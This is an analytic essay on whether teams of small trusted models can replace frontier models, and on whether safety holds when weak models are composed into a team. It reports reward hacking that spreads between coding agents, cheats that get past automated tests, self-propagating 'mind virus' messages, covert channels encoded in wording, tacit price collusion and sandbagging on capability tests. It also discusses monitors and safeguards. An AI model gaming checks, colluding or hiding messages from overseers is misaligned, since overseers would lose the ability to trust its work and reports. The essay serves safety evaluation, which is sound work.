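Qwen3.8-27B's two-point lead over Fable 5 could easily be chance, but the small model with its scaffold is unlikely to be more than 0.8 points worse. It did its own planning. In Liu's experiment with real bug reports, however, a weak model gained nothing from managing a copy of itself. The managing model there had to find the fault in a large program, while a contest problem is short and states everything the solver needs.

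Fable 5 was expensive to run, so it had only one call per problem and could not test and revise its program. Claude Opus 5, another frontier model, improved from 88% to 95% with an earlier version of the scaffold. That was the highest score in the study, although it came from a single pass. The headline result therefore compares a small model using a scaffold with a strong model working without one. The scores are also so close to 100% that a stronger system could do only slightly better on these problems.

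Part of the gain came from completing work that the small model had nearly finished. Of its 500 single calls, 150 reached the 128,000-token limit and 35 produced no program. The scaffold solved 28 of those 35 cases, accounting for 5.6 of the 25.6 points. Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens increased the single-call score only to 70.0%. On one problem, the model found the right approach in a single call but used all 250,000 tokens questioning special cases and never wrote the program. With the scaffold, it recorded the same approach in the plan and finished in five calls. Single-call scores can therefore understate what a small model can do.

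Which model came out ahead also depends on the grading. LiveCodeBench's own software put Fable 5 ahead of Qwen3.8-27B with the scaffold, by 87.4% to 84.4%. Gao and colleagues found two faults in the grading. Programs that read their input in one particular way received the first line over and over, and the answer keys for four problems accepted only one of several valid answers. Fixing both faults put Qwen3.8-27B ahead, adding 8 points to its score and 3 to Fable 5's. Fable 5's programs had never read input in the affected way. The corrections are well documented and apply to every model.

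There is little evidence from repeated tests. *¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* (Blanco, 2026) describes a reproduction with a tool called memdoor that covered only the first ten problems, with five passes each. On average, memdoor's version of the workflow solved 9.8 of the ten problems, a rebuilt copy of the original workflow solved 9.6, and Fable 5 with one call solved 8.0. If Fable 5 always failed the same two problems, those two would explain nearly all of the difference.

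### Giving both models the same scaffold

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a stronger and a weaker model, each with and without a scaffold for very long inputs. The scaffold stores the input in a programming session and shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into parts, calls a model on each part and combines the answers.

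The stronger model was GPT-5, a frontier model from 2025, which passed the parts to the smaller GPT-5-mini. The weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, passed them to copies of itself. It is still a large model, with 480 billion parameters. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Qwen3-Coder alone | Qwen3-Coder with scaffold | GPT-5 with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24 | 20 | 56 | 62 |
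| Research across 1,000 documents (150 questions) | 0 | 0 | 45 | 91 |
| Classifying and counting entries (50 tasks) | 44 | 36 | 48 | 56 |
| Comparing pairs of entries (20 tasks) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 23 | 58 |

The weaker model with the scaffold did better than GPT-5 alone on all four tasks, but worse than GPT-5 in the same scaffold. On three of the tasks, the gap between the two models was wider with the scaffold than without it. Neither model could do the document research unaided because the documents did not fit in its context, so the difference in ability showed only when both had the scaffold.

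The weaker model also cost more to run on three of the tasks. Comparing pairs in the scaffold cost an average of $1.02 per task with Qwen3-Coder and $0.33 with GPT-5.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, struggled in this scaffold until Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples of the larger Qwen3-Coder using the scaffold. Its scores then rose by a median of 28% and came close to those of GPT-5 alone on three long-input tasks. As with the small theorem provers, a larger model supplied the examples of how to split the work.

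*Xolver* reports a similar pattern in mathematics and programming. A team of agents running on QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, often beat o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the system got its best results with the stronger o3-mini-high.

### Training as a substitute for size

In one recent comparison, the small models had the advantage of special training. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent can pick the software tools it needs when there are too many to describe in one prompt. A model splits the user's request into steps, a search program finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model chooses one. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every required tool and no others.

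Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, succeeded on 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of 2,124 requests involving 1,419 tools. Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters, succeeded on 30.6% with the best of four scaffolds and 10.1% with the scaffold the small models used. It received instructions and examples but no training for the task. Without training, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 20.5%. Maverick was released in April 2025 and was well behind the frontier by October 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how small models compare with the best ones.

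The study does provide evidence about which models can plan. When Zhou and colleagues replaced only the model that split the requests, the trained 8-billion-parameter planner did better than both its untrained version and Maverick. The requests were easy to split, since the method assumes that no step needs another's result. The planner's skill carried over to several unfamiliar sets of tools, but on one where tasks required several tools from other fields, Maverick with its best scaffold scored 80.6% to the planner's 72.8%.

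Zhou and colleagues did not measure total computation. The small models made one call to plan and one for each step, while one of Maverick's scaffolds allowed up to five calls per step. Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, points out that the study scored only the choice of tools, not whether an agent completed the user's task.

### Whether a small model is a weak one

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to whether it is too weak to scheme. In single calls, Qwen3.8-27B solved nearly as many contest problems as GPT-5.6-Luna, a commercial model of the same year. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, solved 62%, although that figure comes from a single run on a less reliable service. None of the three studies tested whether its small models could plan a deception.

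Benchmarks give only a rough idea of how far Qwen3.8-27B is behind the frontier. Gao and colleagues tried several sets of mathematics and knowledge questions but dropped them because scores were nearly perfect. On the harder geography questions in *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 20.5 points higher than Qwen3.8-27B, or 9.2 points higher when Qwen reasoned before answering. Fable 5.1 used its own scaffold, which may account for some of the difference.

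METR's time horizons allow a comparison with earlier frontier models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so the frontier models of 2024 had shorter ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for mid-2025, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives those for the following winter, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figure.

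| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026 and includes no Qwen model from that year, but a model's horizon can be estimated from how far it lags behind the frontier. Faisal reports that frontier horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. If Qwen3.8-27B were a year behind a frontier of 40 hours, its horizon would be about four hours, longer than GPT-5's. If it were 18 months behind, its horizon would be about 75 minutes, between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. A small model that is weak by 2026 standards can therefore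 match a model that people treated as untrusted in 2025.

These horizons are imprecise. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January take eight hours or longer, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

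METR's 2025 argument from the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 might also apply to a small model of about the same ability. But it would show only that the small model meets the easier standard of being too weak to cause a catastrophe unnoticed. Users who want the stronger assurance would have to give the model Shlegeris's quiz or a similar test.

Long reasoning makes that assurance harder to obtain. In single calls, Qwen3.8-27B wrote an average of 74,000 tokens per contest problem, far more than a person could read for each piece of a large project. Gao and colleagues tested four other models with reasoning switched off, but not this one, and those tests used the earlier scaffold, which had fewer rounds and ran no tests on the code.

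| Model, without reasoning | Parameters | One call | With the earlier scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 15.0% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 28.2% | 27.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 22.2% | 33.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | about 2.8 trillion | 33.4% | 65.0% |

The two small models, which are the easiest to justify trusting, solved fewer than 30% of the problems even with the scaffold. A limit of 16,000 tokens per call held back some of the models, but raising it to 128,000 did not help either small model when it used the scaffold. Planning sometimes made the results worse. On one problem, Qwen3.6-35B identified the method that had worked in a single call, rejected it as too error-prone and chose a slower one, which a later worker got wrong.

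Some small models matched a frontier model in contest programming, but it is unclear whether they count as weak, and none of the clearly weak models came close. More training on particular skills could change this, as it did for choosing tools, if developers can improve a model's programming without also improving its ability to plan a deception.

### Projects that take days

Each contest problem fits into a single call. Gao and colleagues expect their scaffold to help with code or documents too large for one call, but they did not test this.

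METR's definition of a long task shows why it is hard to predict performance on long projects from performance on short problems. METR does not count solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or models could divide the problems among themselves. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR therefore measures time horizons on work chosen partly because it is hard to split. A frontier model's lead may be smaller on invoices or translations than time horizons suggest, and larger on big software projects than contest problems suggest.

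In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. If pieces of a project behave like these separate tasks, cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces should make each piece much easier, but cutting those into two-minute pieces would add many hand-offs and make the work only slightly easier. Very small pieces would then be worthwhile mainly because they are easier to vote on or check.

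The closest evidence on programming tasks that take a frontier model many steps is Gu and Lin's trial in *Delegent*, where a model with 27 billion parameters, working as a single agent, solved 5 of 30 tasks. A scaffold might have raised its score considerably, as it did in the contests, but the manager would also have had to navigate a large codebase, which Liu's weak manager failed to do.

### Research that depends on a new idea

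In some research, most of the difficulty lies in finding one new idea, such as the central step of a faster algorithm. Much of the work after that is easy to divide among small models, which could prove lemmas, write code or look for counterexamples. Finding the idea is harder to divide, because nobody can list the parts of an algorithm before someone has thought of it. A trusted planner could first ask for a weaker result, or for a list of the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts, but choosing a useful intermediate question may take much of the insight needed to solve the whole problem.

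Small models could also search for an idea by making a very large number of attempts. If one attempt in a million produces the right idea, three million attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Qwen3.8-27B and its scaffold cost 48 cents per contest problem, so three million attempts at that price would cost about $1.4 million. Attempts at a research problem would probably be longer and so cost more.

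Someone would still have to find the correct proof among the failed attempts. A checker that accepts one wrong proof in a thousand would pass about 3,000 wrong proofs along with the correct one. Lean would reject all the wrong proofs, but the small model would then have to write each attempt as a formal proof, which lowers its chance of success. The true chance of success per attempt is unknown and could be anywhere from zero to far better than one in a million.

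Even frontier models do poorly at some research tasks whose answers no program can check. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For work of this kind, matching a frontier model would not be enough to replace a skilled person.

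### Tokens, delay and human labour

With its scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B generated about 186,000 tokens per contest problem, roughly 15 times as many as Fable 5. Computation is harder to compare because Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5's size. At list prices, a problem cost $0.48 with the small model and $0.61 with Fable 5. A 28% increase in the small model's price would remove the difference, and hosting companies' prices for it vary by at least that much. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next cost only about $0.06 per problem because it uses just 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token.

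Users can also run small models on their own machines, where they pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens and control where the model runs. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) includes a test of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model on one consumer graphics card.

The scaffold adds delay because each round waits for the previous one. In the reproduction that Blanco describes, the median run took 40 minutes and cost $0.39. All 50 runs cost $35.79, averaging about $0.72, so a minority of runs must have cost far more than the median. Fifty problems of this difficulty, each depending on the one before, would take about 33 hours at the median speed. If the problems were independent, the workers could solve them all at once.

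Published costs usually exclude the time people spend designing the system. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each cheap model for a set of banking tasks, and in one configuration sent difficult cases to a larger model. The 7% excludes developers' time, and the method needs a way to identify which runs succeeded.

That design work can make a large difference even for strong models. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 39% alone, 51% with the scaffold of Zhang and colleagues, and 66% when they added hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems in that set, the scaffold without hints cut the score from 26% to 6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32%.

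Such labour pays for itself only if the same design serves many tasks. If people spend $*D* on designing a split and its tests, and each task then costs *a* dollars with the frontier model and *b* dollars with the small ones, the design breaks even after

D / (a − b) tasks

At the contest prices, recovering $1,000 spent on design work would take about 7,500 problems with Qwen3.8-27B and about 1,800 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The contest organisers had already written clear problem statements and sample tests, which most projects would also have to pay for. A user who avoids the strong model for safety reasons may accept a net loss, but would still need enough skilled people to decide how to split each new kind of work and to write tests for it.

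## Whether a system of trusted parts can be trusted

The tests that justify trust in a weak model cover one model answering by itself. If a team of such models can plan a deception that no member could plan alone, those tests don't justify trust in the team.

According to the voting formulas, models with the same average score can gain very different amounts from voting. Suppose a model scores 40% on Shlegeris's quiz about strategy and self-knowledge, which has four options per question. If it has a 40% chance of being right on every question, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, a large team of copies would answer nearly every question correctly by voting. If it instead knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it would also score 40%, but voting would add nothing. Testers can tell these cases apart by asking each question many times, but not from the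 average score.

Two formal results rule out a general guarantee that a system of trusted parts can be trusted. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together when neither can reach it alone. In the smallest example, each agent has one capability, and combining the two gives them a third, which is forbidden. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a system in which no agent requests a dangerous program, but a chain of their requests forms one. Neither proof shows how often a real team would do this.

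*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea furthest. It argues that an AI system able to do any task people routinely do might first appear as a network of weaker agents with complementary skills. This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment. The paper also argues that a network's ability could jump when someone introduces better software for distributing the work, which applies to much smaller systems too. Repeating the tests on the individual models would not detect the change, because the models would be the same as before.

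### The case that trust carries over

Meyerson and colleagues think splitting work into tiny steps could make AI safer. A worker with one small, clearly defined job has little information and little ability to affect the world, which makes it easier to confine and audit. Running workers independently makes it harder for them to collude. If small models can do most of the work, users also avoid harmful behaviour that may arise in more powerful models.

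These claims appear in the paper's closing discussion, but the experiment did not test them. The researchers did not plant a saboteur among the workers or give the workers any reason to collude.

The puzzle does show why the argument is plausible. Workers that scheme together need some way to pass the plan along, and each worker in the puzzle handed on only a move and the position of the disks. A worker that altered the position to hide a message would have lost the vote. Open-ended work leaves more room for hidden messages. If each result has 16 equally acceptable wordings, the choice of wording can carry four bits per piece, or 240 bytes over 480 pieces. But the workers would also need to share a code without having agreed on one, which seems far beyond models that fail a test of strategy.

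Independence is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because copies of one model may act alike without exchanging plans. When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a game, 18 chose the same name for a branch of the code. In a pricing game, agents told to maximise their own profits used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny, even after the researchers removed every direct channel between them. These models were much stronger than gpt-4.1-mini. Still, a small model's errors in the Towers of Hanoi being nearly independent is not evidence that copies would differ in their inclinations.

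*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of work at the Alignment Research Center, makes a more general objection in discussing the analysis of a single neural network. It argues that checking neurons one at a time does not rule out deception, even if no single neuron can be deceptive, because deception "lives in how the components interact". Each piece has to be harmless by itself and also unable to coordinate with the others.

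A team of weak models is only partly like a neural network. Training adjusts all the neurons in a network together until the whole network scores well, so they come to work together in ways that nobody designed. Workers in a team are usually separate calls to a model that was never trained as part of that team. The team becomes more like a network if developers train it on its joint results. Developers who want to rely on the parts being weak therefore have a reason to avoid such training, even though it could make the team more capable.

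A team of trusted models can go wrong in three ways. It can scheme deliberately, which requires a hidden aim that persists from call to call and enough combined skill to pursue it. Its members can share a bad habit, such as taking the same shortcut, which requires neither. The team can also cause harm that no member intends, for instance when each model does its own piece properly but none is assigned to check a constraint on the whole task. None of the experiments discussed here looked for deliberate scheming in a team whose members were each too weak to scheme alone. There is much more evidence on the other two kinds of failure.

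### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault, while a cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

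Some agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for about 80% of the 20,111 agents in the study.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
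| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an empty record | 32% |
| New problem for a fresh agent with notes from one that saw an accepted cheat | 39% |
| New problem for a fresh agent with notes from one that saw an empty record | 32% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the workers who then saw them also cheated. Catching a cheat therefore isn't enough to prevent more cheating if workers can still see the rejected code. Workers could infer from the record that the system tolerated cheating, and they could also learn a method that worked when every honest solution failed, so it is hard to separate these two effects.

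Some agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

These results may not transfer to isolated weak workers. Vaid describes the six main models as frontier models, and most of the experiments depended on a shared record that a worker in the million-move puzzle would never see. But seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, so using weak models does not by itself prevent cheating. Not every model cheated, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

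Isolation probably helps. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. However, a worker with an empty context can still read shared files. A new worker in Gao and colleagues' scaffold, for example, would see any cheat an earlier one left in the program.

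A verifier can select cheats even when workers are completely isolated. Suppose each attempt has an independent 7% chance of cheating, and honest code cannot pass a faulty test. A system that keeps trying until something passes will accept a cheat within ten attempts 52% of the time, and within a hundred almost always. Repeated attempts make weak workers more useful, but they also make the system more likely to find a way around the test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating strategies could survive when a system combined candidate answers or chose among them. It also found that agents built on small open-weight models led stronger models to cheat.

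Files can also spread messages that urge an agent to adopt an idea or action and pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested such messages on agents that met in pairs and lost their context between sessions. An agent infected through a file that the system loads into every prompt infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% when the message was in an ordinary file. These rates do not describe ordinary work, because the researchers had evolved the messages to spread. A short warning in the prompt gave almost complete protection, and agents with a task of their own were harder to infect. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

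There is less evidence from real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread among agents through a message board. It is unclear how much the board contributed, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Harm that no worker intends

A worker that sees only its own piece of a task may miss what is wrong with the whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team running on the same model. Ten tasks asked for business advice in situations where US regulators had penalised companies. The other two were software projects. One involved deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and because treatment cost eight times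 as much as discharge, a program could save money by missing cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not. Some agents ignored their colleagues' objections and then left them out of later emails. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

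The effect depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank by more than 90% on the business tasks and the sepsis task, but did not change on the remaining task, a news recommendation system. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. These results don't establish how teams of trusted models would behave, but splitting up work requires the same kind of narrow jobs that caused the trouble here.

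Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack individually. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents that remembered their recent encounters scored points by choosing the same word from two options. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that agents' tendency to follow the majority was generally at least as strong in larger groups, up to 500 agents, for three models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. Workers that never see each other's choices should not drift in this way.

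But voting can distort decisions even when the workers have no contact with each other. Suppose a worker that sorts borderline applications rejects 60% of them, more or less at random. With a margin of three votes, the system rejects 77%, and with a margin of ten it rejects 98%. A large margin helps when one answer is right, but here it turns a slight tendency to reject into rejection of nearly every application.

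Agents that each behave sensibly can also overload a resource they share. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for a limited computing system kept checking the queue, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An ordinary program that limits requests would prevent this, if someone foresaw the problem.

### What the safeguards do and what they cost

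Arguments for trusting a team often rely on three safeguards: workers keep no memory, people or programs can read every message, and nobody changes the plan during the work. The table gives a rough judgement of how each affects the three risks.

| Safeguard | Deliberate scheming | Shared bad habits | Unintended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between calls | Helps a lot, unless files can carry a plan | Limits spreading, but not habits that every copy starts with | Little help, and isolation can make it worse |
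| Readable messages | Help if the reader can follow the work | Help if the reader finds a cheat before others copy it | Help if the reader considers the whole |
| Fixed plan | Helps a lot, because workers cannot change course | Little help if the plan relies on faulty tests | Prevents improvised conflicts, but repeats any omission in the plan |

Workers without memory cannot learn from earlier failures, so they may repeat them many times. Isolation also lowers accuracy somewhat, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues found when subquestions were answered separately. Developers can restore some of the lost information through shared files, but these let workers communicate again, which isolation was meant to prevent. A compromise is to let ordinary code decide which facts pass between workers, and to delete rejected work so that no other worker copies it.

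A person would need about nine hours to read everything that Qwen3.8-27B and its scaffold wrote for an average contest problem. Shorter reasoning would be easier to check, but small models did poorly on those problems without long reasoning. Checks also have to come before the system accepts any work, which delays every hand-off. In one of Vaid's experiments, a teammate warned agents about a cheat, and 20% of them still cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

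A trusted model could monitor the team by reading every agent's context. *Pandora's Toolbox* points out that this would reduce the problem of a group to the problem of a single agent. The main practical doubt it raises is that agents may belong to different parties, which does not apply when one organisation runs the whole team. But a weak monitor may miss a flaw in a very long argument, just as a weak judge may in a debate.

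A fixed plan hurts performance most on work such as debugging, where each discovery can change what to do next. A manager model that is free to change the plan can also plan things it wasn't asked to do, so these safeguards are weakest on much of the work people now want frontier models for.

### Testing the whole system

A test of the whole system should start by measuring what it can do. Testers could give it Shlegeris's quiz with the same splitting, voting, tools and computing budget it has in real work, then compare its score with one worker's. To guard against sandbagging, they would have to train the system, including its planner, on part of the quiz. If the system can plan a deception, its good behaviour in later tests is weaker evidence that it can be trusted, because it may also be able to recognise a test.

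Some systems cannot take such a quiz. The program that ran the million-move puzzle accepts only moves and positions, however clever the workers are. For a system like this, testers should check whether a worker can step outside its role by starting new calls, editing the plan or leaving files for later workers. The quiz is more important for general systems of a manager and workers, which can take it.

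Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks, across many kinds of thinking, that a network routinely solves but no member can solve alone, and for groups of agents that form lasting, heavily used connections. Any successful decomposition lets a network do more than its members can alone to some extent, since that is its purpose. Trust depends on whether the added ability stays within the job. The proposal needs a team that gets better at writing code but no better at the quiz.

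Other tests would measure behaviour. Like Shen and colleagues, testers can run one worker and the whole team on the same tasks, and score both the result and how well it respects the constraints. They can also plant an accepted cheat or a hostile message and count how many later pieces of work it affects. Roughly, a message keeps spreading if the chance of passing it on, multiplied by the number of agents each infected agent meets, is greater than one. At the 55% rate in *Mind Viruses*, two contacts are enough, while at 17% it takes six.

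Testers need many complete runs to show that serious failures are rare. If a system finishes *n* independent projects without a serious failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one project in a thousand fails, they would need about 3,000 projects without a serious failure. With 480 pieces per project and a voting margin of three, that is about 4.4 million model calls, not many more than the million-move puzzle needed. The calls are affordable if the workers are cheap, but someone also has to examine all 3,000 finished projects closely enough to notice a serious failure. The test also has to be repeated whenever a new planner or prompt changes what the team can do.
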